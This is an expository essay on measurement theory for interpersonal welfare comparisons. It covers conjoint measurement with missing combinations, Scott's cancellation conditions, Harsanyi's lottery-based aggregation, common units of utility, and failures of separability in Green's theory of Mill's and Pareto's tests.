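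Now suppose that (hovel, mansion) exists too, and that the judge likes it less than (cottage, cottage). Then *q* < *s*, and since *s* < *r*, we have *q* < *r*. As *q* and *r* add up to more than 1, *r* is more than ½. Also, *p* < 1 + *s* < 1 + *r*, so *p*/*r* is less than 1 + 1/*r*, which is less than 3. The extra comparison has narrowed the range of *p*/*r* from anything above 1 to between 1 and 3.

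The opposite answer would have helped much less, because it would have ruled out the first solution above but not the second, and left the ratio without an upper limit.

Three more combinations are missing from these rows: (hovel, hovel), (cottage, hovel) and (mansion, palace). Including them would add no information, because the inequalities already imply that the first two rank below all the other states and the third ranks above them.

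### When no numbers fit

Let us keep the new comparison but swap the states with ranks 5 and 6, so that the judge prefers (hovel, palace) to (mansion, cottage). A better house for either person is still always an improvement, but the system no longer has a solution. These three comparisons conflict:

- (hovel, palace) is better than (mansion, cottage),
- (mansion, mansion) is better than (cottage, palace), and
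- (cottage, cottage) is better than (hovel, mansion).

Among the three better states, *i* has a hovel, a mansion and a cottage, and *j* has a palace, a mansion and a cottage. Each person has the same three houses among the three worse states, but they are paired differently. So when we add the three inequalities, both sides have the same total, and we get 0 > 0. The judge has violated double cancellation, though we never assumed that rule.

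There is a contradiction of this kind whenever a finite system has no solution. We can find it by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. To eliminate *q*, we add each inequality that sets a lower limit on *q* to each one that sets an upper limit, first multiplying by whole numbers if necessary so that *q* drops out. If the resulting inequalities have a solution, so do the original ones, because we can choose a value for *q* between its highest lower limit and its lowest upper limit. Once every unknown is gone, either everything left is true or we have 0 > 0. In the second case, we can trace the contradiction back to a list of the judge's comparisons, some perhaps counted more than once.

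The logician Dana Scott published a theorem based on this idea in 1964. Bouyssou and Pirlot's version uses two lists of *m* states, in which each level of each person's interest appears as often in one list as in the other. If each of the first *m* − 1 states in one list is at least as good as its partner in the other, the last state must not be better than its partner. A complete ranking of a finite set of states has an additive representation if and only if it satisfies this condition for every *m*, no matter which combinations of interest levels are missing from the set. Separability follows from the condition for *m* = 2, double cancellation from *m* = 3 and triple cancellation from *m* = 4.

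Amos Tversky proved a closely related result in the same year. If adding up a judge's comparisons shows that *x* and some other states are at least as good as *y* and the same other states, the judge must find *x* at least as good as *y*. In the example, adding the last two of the three comparisons puts (mansion, cottage) and (cottage, mansion) ahead of (hovel, palace) and (cottage, mansion). The shared state cancels, so (mansion, cottage) should be better than (hovel, palace). Tversky's *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* (1967) extended the theory to incomplete rankings, infinite sets, and formulas that multiply terms as well as add them.

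### Conditions without end

In the continuous theory, separability and double cancellation are enough to exclude every contradiction. No finite list of rules is enough for all finite sets. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, for every *m* there is a ranking that satisfies Scott's condition up to *m* and violates it at *m* + 1.

For sets of a given size, a finite list of conditions is enough, but it can be long. Ng (2023), in *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement*, worked out the simplest list for two components with five levels each and no ties. It contains 410 conditions in addition to those for smaller tables, none of them redundant. If we count conditions as the same when they differ only by exchanging the two components or reversing the ranking, 105 remain.

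This matters if we want to know whether people in general have preferences of the right kind. We can ask whether it is plausible that people's concern for others is separable, but hardly anyone has an opinion about 410 separate conditions.

For a particular judge, it matters much less. We can check whether the system has a solution by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear inequalities. If it does, we can find the range of each gap by maximizing and minimizing it. Decision analysts use a similar method called UTA, in which people rank a few alternatives that they know well. They don't have to state exact indifferences between imaginary alternatives, as they would to build a standard sequence. The program also returns a single solution, but Bouyssou and Pirlot caution that this solution has no special status, because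 it depends on an arbitrary choice of what to optimize.

### When finite comparisons fix a scale

A finite number of strict preferences cannot fix the ratio between two gains, because if some numbers satisfy all the strict inequalities, so do slightly different ones. Indifferences give equations, so they are more informative. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) relates uniqueness to whether the judge's indifferences give enough linearly independent equations (ones where none follows from the others).

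Our example has five gaps. One of them is the unit, so we need four independent equations. Suppose that the judge is indifferent between four pairs of the nine states:

| Equally good states | Equation |
|---|---|
| (cottage, palace) and (mansion, cottage) | *q* + *r* = 1 |
| (hovel, palace) and (cottage, mansion) | *r* = *s* |
| (hovel, mansion) and (cottage, cottage) | *q* = *s* |
| (mansion, hovel) and (hovel, cottage) | *p* = 1 + *s* |

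The only solution is *q* = *r* = *s* = ½ and *p* = 1½. If we double these numbers and put *j*'s hovel at 0, the cottage is at 3, the mansion at 4 and the palace at 5. This is the scale we found earlier with a standard sequence, but this time we didn't need a shack or a cabin. We were lucky to have exact matches, which, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, are exceptional when there are only a few levels.

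Knowing more than the order of the states would also help. Peter Fishburn, who wrote the 1967 paper on incomplete product sets, later studied functions that already assign a number to each available combination, in *Additive representations of real-valued functions on subsets of product sets*. If we had such numbers for the eight original states, and they came from a sum, we could find every gap by subtraction. For instance, *p* is the number for (mansion, cottage) minus the number for (mansion, hovel), and *r* is the number for (cottage, palace) minus the number for (cottage, mansion). So the ranges in the example are wide mainly because we have only an order and only a few levels, and less because combinations are missing.

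### Interests that come in steps

Scott's conditions are not sufficient for infinite sets. A ranking can satisfy all of them and still violate the Archimedean condition. Sums of numbers can then represent any finite set of its comparisons, but no single assignment of numbers represents them all. In 1974, Jean-Yves Jaffray found conditions that are necessary and sufficient for infinite sets. Gonzales (2013), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, calls them "hardly testable".

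Gonzales considers an intermediate case, in which some components vary finely and others come in steps. His example is medical decisions, in which money and length of life can vary by small amounts but states of health generally can't. In a community, *i*'s and *k*'s interests might depend on their incomes, while *j*'s depends on which of four kinds of house *j* has.

Suppose that *i*'s interest and *k*'s interest can each vary enough to balance any change in the other people's interests. To compare *j*'s mansion and palace, we keep *i*'s level fixed and find the change in *k*'s level that balances *j*'s move from one to the other. By separability, the answer doesn't depend on *i*'s level. Nor does it depend on anyone else's, because we can use *i*'s interest to balance changes in theirs. So if a sum represents the judge's ranking of *i*'s and *k*'s levels, we can extend it to *j*, who gets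 a full interval scale even with only four levels. To get such a sum for *i* and *k*, we need double cancellation (the version for indifferences) and the Archimedean condition. If three people's interests vary in this way, separability makes double cancellation unnecessary.

One such person is not enough to guarantee that a sum represents the ranking. In Gonzales's counterexample, translated into houses, *i*'s level can be any number and *j* has four kinds of house. The judge values moving *j* from a hovel to a cottage as much as raising *i* from 0 to 2, and as much as raising *i* from 0.5 to 2.5, so any sum must count these two rises equally. But the judge values moving *j* from a mansion to a palace as much as the first rise and more than the second. No sum can therefore represent the ranking, although the ranking satisfies separability, the Archimedean condition and the version of double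 cancellation for indifferences.

It is a strong assumption that a change in one person's income could make up for anything that happens to anyone else. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, needs only restricted solvability for *i* and *k*, but we can then no longer measure every change exactly. Suppose that *i*'s and *k*'s interests can each vary by 1 unit. If *j*'s move from a mansion to a palace balances a loss of 0.7 units, we know its size exactly. But if *j*'s move from a hovel to a cottage outweighs everything that *i* and *k* could lose together, we know only that it is worth more than 2 units. It is therefore more than 2.8 times as large as the move to the palace, but we can't set an upper limit on how much larger it is.

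Gonzales describes such scales as "between ordinal and cardinal". Levels linked by exact balances share an interval scale, but we know only the minimum distance between groups of linked levels. Where neither *i* nor *k* can balance a step alone, the theorem requires an additional cancellation rule. With more than three people, it also allows such gaps in only one person's interest. If two people had them, comparisons between their largest steps could form a separate finite system where *i* and *k* would not help and all of Scott's conditions would matter again.

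### Ranges or an idealized scale

One argument for reporting only ranges is that people make only finitely many comparisons. Any further precision comes from assumptions about comparisons that the judge hasn't made and perhaps couldn't make. Tversky quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who doubted that a rational person must have preferences about "highly hypothetical situations, which he will never face in real life". Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, raises a practical difficulty with unrestricted solvability. Each exact balance introduces a new level, which requires further balances, so the set of levels grows without end.

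But finitely many comparisons set only bounds on length too. Suppose Bouyssou and Pirlot's islander has just five rods and can lay only some of them end to end. The lengths 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit everything the islander observes, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. In the first set, the second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth together, at 35 each. In the second set, they are longer, at 33 against 32. We respond by looking for a finer standard, which narrows the ranges, rather than concluding that the rods have no exact lengths.

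This kind of idealization is normal. According to *Measurement Problems of Theory and Application*, almost all the structures mathematicians study are infinite and free of error, though no actual measurement is either. Narens (1974) examines how sequences of finite structures can approximate infinite ones.

This reply is good if finer levels exist and comparing them would narrow the ranges towards a single value. That is plausible for housing, since we can always add a shack or a few square metres. But besides making the numbers more precise, continuity combined with separability and double cancellation rules out judges like Green's inconsistent one. Assuming continuity is therefore partly a prediction about what the judge would prefer, and that prediction could be wrong.

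If an interest comes in steps, or the states needed to divide a step are contradictory, nothing narrows the ranges. The judge's trade-offs can then support no more than a range, and choosing a value inside it would add information that the judge's preferences don't contain.

Accepting ranges creates a problem for Green, whose theorem about Mill and Pareto requires more than a set of numbers for each judge. His proof adjusts people's interests by small amounts, which is impossible if all interests come in steps. It also requires different judges to share the same scales. If one judge's preferences put the ratio of two gains between 1 and 3, and another's put it between 2 and 5, the judges may or may not agree on the ratio. Looking for shared scales means multiplying each judge's unknown weight for each person by that person's unknown interest, so the system is no longer linear. Tversky's general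 theorem covers such products, but he acknowledges that it provides neither simple testable conditions nor a procedure for finding the numbers.

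## The view that the scale should come from a source other than trade-offs between people

Every scale so far has come from sacrifices of one person's interest for another's. To learn how much *j* gains, we had to vary *i*'s interest too, so it mattered which combinations of interests exist. Sacrifices may also measure the wrong thing. A judge might consider *j*'s moves from a hovel to a cottage and from a cottage to a mansion equally large gains, but sacrifice more of *i*'s interest for the first because *j* starts out worse off. A standard sequence would then count the first gain as larger. If we could measure gains in some other way, we could separate the size of a gain from its priority, and perhaps do without free variation.

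### Lotteries

Suppose *j* finds a cottage for certain as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of a palace and a 40% chance of a hovel, and finds a mansion for certain as good as the same lottery with the chance of the palace raised to 80%. We can then put the hovel at 0, the cottage at 3, the mansion at 4 and the palace at 5. These are the same numbers that the standard sequence gave, but we obtained them without any trade-offs between people.

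The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this method is consistent. *j*'s preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy *independence*, which means that if *j* prefers one lottery to another, *j* still prefers it after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. If they do, there is a utility function such that *j* always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and this function is an interval scale.

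The method assumes that *j* can rank lotteries between any two social states, rather than that each person's interest can vary freely. This assumption is easier to defend because we can toss a coin to decide between two possible states, however closely people's interests are tied together in each.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, extended the method from individuals to society. He assumed that each person's preferences and the social ranking all satisfy these axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody is. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, give a short one:

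1. For each lottery, we list everybody's expected utility. Because we can mix any two lotteries, the set of these lists is convex.
2. If two lotteries have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so society is too. Social utility therefore depends only on the list.
3. If we mix two lotteries half and half, the list and the social utility both end up halfway between the original ones. The same holds for other proportions.
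4. On a convex set, only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves in this way.

The convex set can be as thin as a line segment, so the sum exists even if no two people's interests can vary independently.

These assumptions rule out a concern for equality, even though they look weak. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains this with an example that also works for two people. Suppose a coin toss gives one person a utility of 20 and the other 0. Both have an expected utility of 10, so both find the toss as good as having 10 for certain, and society must agree. But if society doesn't care which of them wins, it finds the toss as good as either outcome. It must therefore find (20, 0) as good as (10, 10). Anyone who disagrees has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, and relaxing one slightly isn't enough. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if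 society nearly respects unanimity, its ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

### When the weights are unique

Suppose that *i* and *j* always live in the same kind of house, and that both have the utilities 0, 3, 4 and 5 for the four kinds. If these are also the social utilities, any two weights for *i* and *j* that add up to 1 will fit, such as 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 2 and −1. So we can't tell whether both people's interests count positively, or whether one person's interest counts for nothing or even negatively.

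According to Coulhon and Mongin, Peter Fishburn showed in 1984 that the weights are unique exactly when, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, call this condition Independent Prospects. They say that Harsanyi's proof used it implicitly, and that Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border later showed that the weighted sum exists without it.

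The condition sounds like a form of free variation, but lotteries can satisfy it when states alone can't. Suppose that *i* and *j* still always live in the same kind of house, but that *j*'s utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 4. We compare a cottage for certain with a chance of a palace and otherwise a hovel:

| Chance of a palace | *i*'s expected utility (cottage: 3) | *j*'s expected utility (cottage: 1) | Who is not indifferent |
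|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2.4 | only *j* |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1 | only *i* |

The different attitudes to risk therefore make the weights unique, even though no two states differ in only one person's welfare. But if *i*'s and *j*'s utilities were almost the same, a small error in measuring the differences between them could change the weights a great deal.

Where the weights are not unique, Coulhon and Mongin suggest leaving people out until the remaining utilities are independent. In the first example, we would drop either *i* or *j*. Coulhon and Mongin admit that the choice is arbitrary, and reject the argument that, since either person carries the same information, it doesn't matter which one we drop.

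Even unique weights need not be equal. If society gives *j* twice the weight, we can make the weights equal by doubling *j*'s utilities, so equality means nothing until we have chosen the units. Coulhon and Mongin therefore consider a rule that covers every list of utility functions people might have. If the social utility of a state depends only on the numbers that people's utility functions assign to it, the weights must be the same whatever those functions are. If the rule also treats people alike, the weights must be equal. Every combination of utility levels does occur in this proof, but because people could have had different preferences rather than because there is a state for each combination.

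*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) instead derives equal weights from "polar" alternatives, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. If everybody's utilities run from 0 to 1, the social utility of a polar alternative is the weight of the person it is best for, plus the constant. A planner who is indifferent between the polar alternatives must therefore give everyone the same weight. This derivation again needs some of the most demanding combinations that free variation requires. In a community where people's homes never differ by more than ten square metres, for example, no state gives one person the best home and the others the worst.

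### Lotteries for Green's judges

Harsanyi's theorem uses each person's own preferences over lotteries. This creates a difficulty for Green, whose interest relations rank states rather than lotteries. We can't infer how well a gamble on a palace serves *j*'s interest from *j*'s willingness to take it.

We can avoid this by using only the judge's preferences over lotteries. If we had a number for each of the eight states in the system, and the numbers came from a sum, we could find every gap by subtraction. Lotteries provide such numbers. *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach* (Wakker, 1991) mentions 1976 work by Fishburn that combines lotteries with incomplete product sets in this way.

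To check whether the judge's utilities come from a sum, we need only test whether the judge is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each person the same chance of each interest level. This condition is necessary because the expected value of a sum depends only on these chances. With finitely many states, it is also sufficient, whichever combinations are missing. If no sum fits the utilities, linear algebra provides positive and negative weights for the states that cancel out for every interest level but not for the utilities. We can scale the positive weights to add up to 1 to form one lottery, and do the same with the sizes of the negative weights to form another. These lotteries violate the condition because they give each person the same chance of each interest level but have different expected utilities.

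So one condition on lotteries replaces Scott's endless list of conditions on states, but it is a strong one. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether *i* and *j* both get a palace or both get a hovel. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the palace and which the hovel. Each person has an even chance of a palace in both lotteries, so the judge must be indifferent between them, even though only the second leaves *i* and *j* unequal.

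The resulting scale also depends on the judge's attitude to risk. If the judge dislikes gambling with *j*'s housing, gains near the top of the scale are measured as smaller. The measured size of a gain no longer depends on the sacrifices the judge would make for it, but it still depends on the risks the judge would take.

### Comparing gains directly

A simpler approach is to ask which of two gains is larger. If *f* is *j*'s scale, the gain from level *a* to level *b* is *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*). This is the sum of *f*(*b*) and −*f*(*a*), so measuring differences is a special case of conjoint measurement in which the two components are the final level and the starting level. Wakker notes that monotonicity is "reversed" for the starting level, because a better starting level makes the gain smaller.

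Here the cancellation condition means that if the gain from *a* to *b* is at least as large as the gain from *a*′ to *b*′, and the gain from *b* to *c* is at least as large as the gain from *b*′ to *c*′, then the gain from *a* to *c* is at least as large as the gain from *a*′ to *c*′. When we add the first two inequalities, the terms for *b* and *b*′ cancel.

These comparisons involve only *j*'s interest, so it doesn't matter how *i*'s and *j*'s interests are tied together. The product set now consists of all pairs of *j*'s levels. That set may be incomplete too, since someone may be able to compare small improvements but not large ones. Wakker reports that Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne studied difference measurement on such incomplete sets in 1974.

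Suppose that we can compare only moves of at most ten square metres. A gain might require eight extra square metres for someone in a small home, twelve in a medium-sized home and eight in a large one. The comparisons then stop at the medium-sized home, where the move is too large. We met the same problem with the judge who wants *i* to do well and *j* to do badly. With differences, we can solve it by using smaller gains. A quarter of the gain might require two, three and two square metres, so we can compare it at every size of home. Four of these smaller gains make up the original one, and by the cancellation condition the eight square metres are worth the same in the small home as in the large one.

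The drawback is that we have to take comparisons of gains as given, although no choice between states reveals them. Green's claim that a decent house makes the largest difference to someone in a hovel is a comparison of this kind, and most people would accept it. It is less clear that anyone can reliably judge whether moving from a cottage to a mansion is a larger gain than moving from a mansion to a palace. To add up different people's gains, we also need to compare *i*'s gains with *j*'s, which is more controversial.

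We also can't tell from the size of *j*'s gains what a judge would give up for them. Suppose that the true interests of *i* and *j* are *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ, and that a judge ranks states by √*v*ᵢ + √*v*ⱼ. Conjoint measurement would yield the square roots, while comparisons of gains would yield *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ. Neither method is wrong, and their results differ because the square roots include the extra priority that this judge gives to people who are badly off.

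### Joining lives like rods

Neither lotteries nor comparisons of gains fix the scale's zero point. This doesn't affect how we rank states of a fixed community by the sum of people's interests, but it affects what the sum means. Nebel (2023) points out in *The Sum of Well-Being* that two systems at 2 degrees Celsius do not have a combined temperature of 4 degrees. Adding the readings only gives the total number of degrees by which the systems are above the freezing point of water. Similarly, an interval scale lets us add people's gains and losses but not their well-being.

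We can add lengths because we can join two rods end to end. *Extensive measurement* requires an operation like this. Comparisons of length are complete and transitive, and how we group the rods when joining them doesn't affect the total length. If one rod is longer than another, it remains longer when we join the same third rod to both, and no rod is infinitely longer than another. When these five conditions hold, we can assign numbers so that the number for a combination is the sum of the numbers for its parts. We can choose only the unit, since anything that makes no difference when joined to something else must be assigned zero.

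Nebel looks for an operation that would do this for well-being. One possibility is to join segments of a life. But then only the quality of the separate segments can matter, not their order or how they fit together. A life that gets steadily better couldn't be better than one with equally good segments in the opposite order. Achieving a goal after years of work would count for no more than an equally pleasant success that took no work. And for any wonderful life, a long enough series of barely worthwhile segments would be better.

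We could instead combine whole lives into populations and compare the populations. If we ask which population is better, the five conditions hold only if a population's goodness is the sum of the goodness of its lives. Egalitarians deny that it is, though many of them still want to talk about total well-being. If we ask which population contains more well-being, we presuppose the sum that we wanted to explain. If we ask which population is better for its members, the conditions fail, because they imply that a large enough population with mediocre lives would be better for its members than a small population with excellent lives would be for its own.

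A third possibility is that one person lives several lives in a row without remembering the earlier ones. Some theories of personal identity rule this out. The conditions also imply that someone with a good life should want to live it again as many times as possible. Nebel concludes from these problems only that we can't take a sum of well-being for granted, not that there isn't one.

Extensive measurement replaces free variation with another demanding assumption, that we can join any two objects. For example, no life could contain both Joan of Arc's last moments and a piece of the guitarist Jerry Garcia's childhood. Nebel allows us to replace each segment with an equally good one that fits, much as Green could replace the village's only bakery with an inn.

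Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, assumes all this works and asks what follows for society. The social states must also be things we can join. In one example they are bundles of public goods, which we join by adding them together, so nobody's goods have to vary separately from anyone else's. Suppose the social ranking also satisfies the five conditions. If we can't compare different people's well-being, the result is a dictatorship, in which the social ranking always follows a single person's. If we can, a few further conditions, such as respecting unanimity and treating people alike, lead to classical utilitarianism. Nebel compares this with Harsanyi's theorem, which uses mixing instead of joining.

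This result also covers populations of different sizes, for which the zero is essential. But Green's community is fixed, so he needs only gains and losses and does not have to accept the controversial claims about lives that a true zero requires.

### A change that benefits everyone equally

Caradonna and Raines look for the unit in the social states themselves. Their simplest example is the commodity that adds one unit to everybody's utility with each extra unit. If a state (*x*₁, *x*₂) contains amounts of this commodity and one other good, each person *s* has a utility of the form

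*u*ₛ = *x*₁ + *v*ₛ(*x*₂).

People may disagree about the second good, but we can treat all these utilities as amounts of the first.

In general, the unit need not be an actual good. Let φₜ be a transformation that turns each state into another state, with one such transformation for every number *t*. We require that φ₀ leave every state as it is, and that applying φₜ and then φᵣ have the same effect as applying φₜ₊ᵣ. The family is a *common unit* if

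*u*ₛ(φₜ(*x*)) = *u*ₛ(*x*) + *t*

for every person *s*, every state *x*, and every *t* for which the transformation is possible. For example, φₜ could multiply the amounts of all goods by e to the power of *t*.

Caradonna and Raines need changes that affect everyone by the same amount, whereas free variation requires changes that affect one person alone. The states only have to form a convex open set with at least two dimensions. For example, homes whose floor areas differ by less than *e* square metres form such a set for every positive *e*, if we leave out the largest and smallest homes.

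Applied to one person, the method adds no information to that person's ranking. Caradonna and Raines prove that every utility function has a unit of this kind, and that each unit determines the utility function up to the choice of zero. If we stretch one end of *j*'s scale, we have switched to another unit. The restriction comes from requiring the same unit for everybody.

Utility functions have a common unit only if, at each state, there is some direction of change in which everybody's utility rises at a rate of 1. There is no such direction if we can multiply people's rates of change by weights that add up to 1 and get a total of zero in every direction, because in the direction we need, the total would be 1. Suppose that *i*'s utility is *x*₁ and *j*'s is 2*x*₁. Twice *i*'s rate minus *j*'s rate is always zero, and the weights 2 and −1 add up to 1, so there is no common unit. There is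 also none if *i* and *j* want exactly opposite things. Caradonna and Raines prove that a common unit exists if there are no such weights at any state, provided that the number of independent directions in which people's utilities change is the same at every state.

They then consider a planner who receives utilities with a common unit and uses them only to compare gains and losses. The planner ranks any two states by people's utilities in those states alone, prefers a change that benefits someone and harms nobody, and treats people alike. Such a planner must rank states by the unweighted sum of utilities. The proof works because people could have any utilities at any finite number of states and still share a common unit. As in Coulhon and Mongin's theorem, all combinations of utilities occur across possible preferences instead of across states.

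### Too many units

How good the sum is depends on the choice of unit, and the same preferences may allow several units. Suppose people rank lotteries over sums of money by expected utility and always prefer more money. One common unit is a shift of a fixed amount of probability from the lowest prize to the highest. Adding up the resulting utilities gives everyone a scale of the same length from worst to best. Another unit is the multiplication of the chances of all prizes except the lowest by the same factor. The resulting utilities are logarithms, so adding them up ranks lotteries by the product of people's expected utilities above the worst prize, a rule named after the mathematician John Nash.

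These rules can rank the same options differently. Suppose, on scales from 0 to 1, a middle prize is worth 0.9 to *i* and 0.2 to *j*, while an even chance of the highest and lowest prizes is worth 0.5 to both. The middle prize has the larger sum (1.1 against 1), but the lottery has the larger product (0.25 against 0.18). Moving probability between other prizes gives other units, each with its own weights in Harsanyi's sum. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, the only other possibilities are combinations of these two types.

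Caradonna and Raines apply their theory to a choice between two taxes that bring in the same revenue. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their income on the first of two goods. Tax A raises the price of the first good and tax B the price of the second. One common method measures a household's utility by the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. The sum of these amounts favours B, but the amounts have no common unit, and they call the sum "incoherent". Their own unit is an increase in both goods by the same proportion, and using it favours A.

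However, the households' preferences allow other common units. We can represent them by √*x*₂ + ½√*x*₁, √*x*₂ + √*x*₁ and √*x*₂ + 2√*x*₁, so raising √*x*₂ by *t* raises all three utilities by *t*. If we instead divide these utilities by ½, 1 and 2 respectively, raising √*x*₁ by *t* raises all three by *t*. The table shows the total loss from small tax increases, relative to the revenue. We can compare the losses only within a row.

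| Unit | Loss under A | Loss under B | Better tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at reference prices (not a common unit) | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |
| Proportional increase in both goods | 0.65 | 0.88 | A |
| Increase in √*x*₁ | 0.53 | 0.83 | A |
| Increase in √*x*₂ | 0.75 | 0.66 | B |

We can't reject B just because the money measure has no common unit, since another measure that has one also favours B. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge in general that a planner needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose between units, and in this example the whole decision depends on those reasons.

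### Units of interest

Caradonna and Raines measure preferences, and they explicitly don't claim that their numbers measure how well off people feel. To measure interests instead, we could replace each person's preference relation with their interest relation. A unit would be a change that serves everyone's interest equally, whether or not they want it. The mathematics would stay the same, but some of its assumptions would be harder to satisfy. Interest relations would have to be complete, so no two lives could be incomparable. In every state, some small change would also have to affect each person's interest. This assumption fails if an interest consists in having enough food and people already have enough.

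However, the method works in some cases where free variation fails. Suppose again that a person's interest is their income minus *c* times the average income. If *c* is 0.5, free variation requires negative incomes. But raising everyone's income by 2*t* also raises the average by 2*t*, so everyone's interest rises by *t*. This is a common unit, though not the only one, and it requires no negative incomes. If *c* is 1, interests always add up to zero, so no change can serve everybody's interest better and there is no common unit.

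A common unit of interest is still not enough for Green's theorem, which requires that each judge's preferences be represented by a sum with one term per person. Suppose a judge ranks states by the interest of the worst-off person. Raising everyone's interest by the same amount in two states never changes which of them this judge prefers, so the judge's preferences are compatible with the common unit. But no such sum represents them if people's interests can vary independently, even by a little.

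## Whether concern for one person's interest is independent of how others fare

A judge who looks only at the worst-off person violates separability. Every theory that represents a judge's preferences by a sum needs separability, at least among nearby states, and having more combinations of interests or a common unit doesn't make it easier to satisfy. It is easier to test than continuity or solvability because it has definite implications for how people care about each other. Green expects that if people reject any of his assumptions about interests and preferences, it will be this one.

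### Envy

Green's own example of what separability excludes is an envious judge. Suppose that a person's interest is their wealth. The judge *i* wants people who are poorer than *i* to become slightly richer, and people who are richer than *i* to become slightly poorer. For instance, *i* could rank states by

2*w*ᵢ − |*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ|,

where *w* is wealth. If *i* has 10, the judge would rather *j* had 15 than 16, because the totals are 15 and 14. If *i* has 20, the totals are 35 and 36, so the judge would rather *j* had 16. Separability requires *i* to rank *j*'s levels in the same order in both cases, so no sum with one term per person represents this judge.

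Dropping separability would not by itself make room for envy in Green's theory. Suppose that in a community of two, *j*'s interest rises from 15 to 16 while *i*'s stays at 10. Because *i*'s interest is unchanged and *j* prefers the change, nonpaternalism requires *i* to accept it. In a larger community, two envious people can both oppose a third person's gain without violating nonpaternalism, since each can cite the other's objection. But they would still violate the assumption that judges agree about how changes in one person's interest compare. Judges who wish everyone well are therefore a more serious challenge to separability in particular.

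### Caring about the minimum

Green describes a community of three such people. Their interests *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ can each be any number from zero up, and each person ranks states by the minimum of half their own interest and the full interests of the other two. For person 1, four states compare as follows:

| Interests of 1, 2 and 3 | Half of 1's interest | Lowest interest of 2 and 3 | Value to person 1 |
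|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | ½ | 2 | ½ |
| (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two states differ only in person 1's interest, which rises from 1 to 2, and so do the last two. Separability therefore requires person 1 to have the same preference in both pairs, but person 1 prefers (2, 2, 2) to (1, 2, 2) and is indifferent between (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0).

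This indifference also violates another of Green's assumptions, that people prefer whatever serves their own interest better when no one else's interest is affected. Green says that preferences in the example are evidently determined by interests. They are in the sense that they depend on nothing else, but his own condition requires more than that. The example also violates agreement between judges. If everyone is at 2 and person 1 rises to 3, that matters to person 1 but not to person 2. So the example doesn't show what happens when separability alone fails.

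Mill's test and Pareto's still agree in this community. Suppose Mill's test permits a change but someone outside the group, *k*, opposes it. The change doesn't lower *k*'s own interest, so *k* must oppose it because another person, *h*, ends up below the old minimum. Then *h*'s interest has fallen, so *h* must belong to the group that supports the change. But *h* counts only half of their own interest, so the new minimum is even lower for *h* than for *k*, and *h* opposes the change too, which contradicts *h*'s support for it. The two tests can therefore agree without separability, although Green's Theorem 2 assumes it.

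Green concludes that his results are plausibly robust to this kind of failure, and leaves the question to further research. The answer depends on how much people care about themselves. Suppose that each person counts their own interest at double its value instead of half. In a move from (4, 4, 4) to (3, 5, 5), the value to person 1 rises from 4 to 5, while the value to each of the others falls from 4 to 3. Mill's test permits the move because it serves the interests of persons 2 and 3, but Pareto's test does not permit it. However, these preferences violate nonpaternalism. In a move from (4, 2, 4) to (3, 2, 4), persons 1 and 3 are indifferent and person 2's interest stays the same, yet person 2 objects.

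Green also notes that we can approximate the minimum by preferences that do satisfy separability. For example, person 1 could rank states by

−(2/*x*₁)ˢ − (1/*x*₂)ˢ − (1/*x*₃)ˢ,

and the others likewise. As *s* grows, the largest of the three fractions matters more and more, and it belongs to whoever has the smallest of *x*₁/2, *x*₂ and *x*₃. If all interests are positive, these preferences satisfy the assumptions of Green's theorem for every positive *s*. The minimum is therefore a limiting case of communities in which the tests agree anyway, and tells us less about preferences that are far from any sum.

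In this case, we also cannot learn the size of gains from trade-offs. If half of person 1's interest is the minimum, no improvement for person 2 can make up for a loss to person 1. No gain exactly balances a sacrifice, so there are no standard sequences.

### Fixing the order of people

The envious judge's ranking does come from a sum on each side of the line where *i* and *j* are equally rich. The sum is *w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ when *j* is poorer than *i* and 3*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ when *j* is richer.

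Something similar is true of many judges who give priority to the worse off. Suppose a judge multiplies the lowest of three interests by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. Should *i* drop from 15 to 10 so that *j* can rise from 2 to 5?

| *k*'s level | Total if *i* has 15 and *j* has 2 | Total if *i* has 10 and *j* has 5 | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 20 | yes |
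| 20 | 56 | 55 | no |

The weight of *j*'s interest relative to *i*'s depends on how *k* fares, so separability fails. *j*'s interest counts twice as much as *i*'s when *k* is worst off, but only one and a half times as much when *k* is best off. As long as the order of the three people stays the same, the weights don't change and the judge's preferences satisfy separability.

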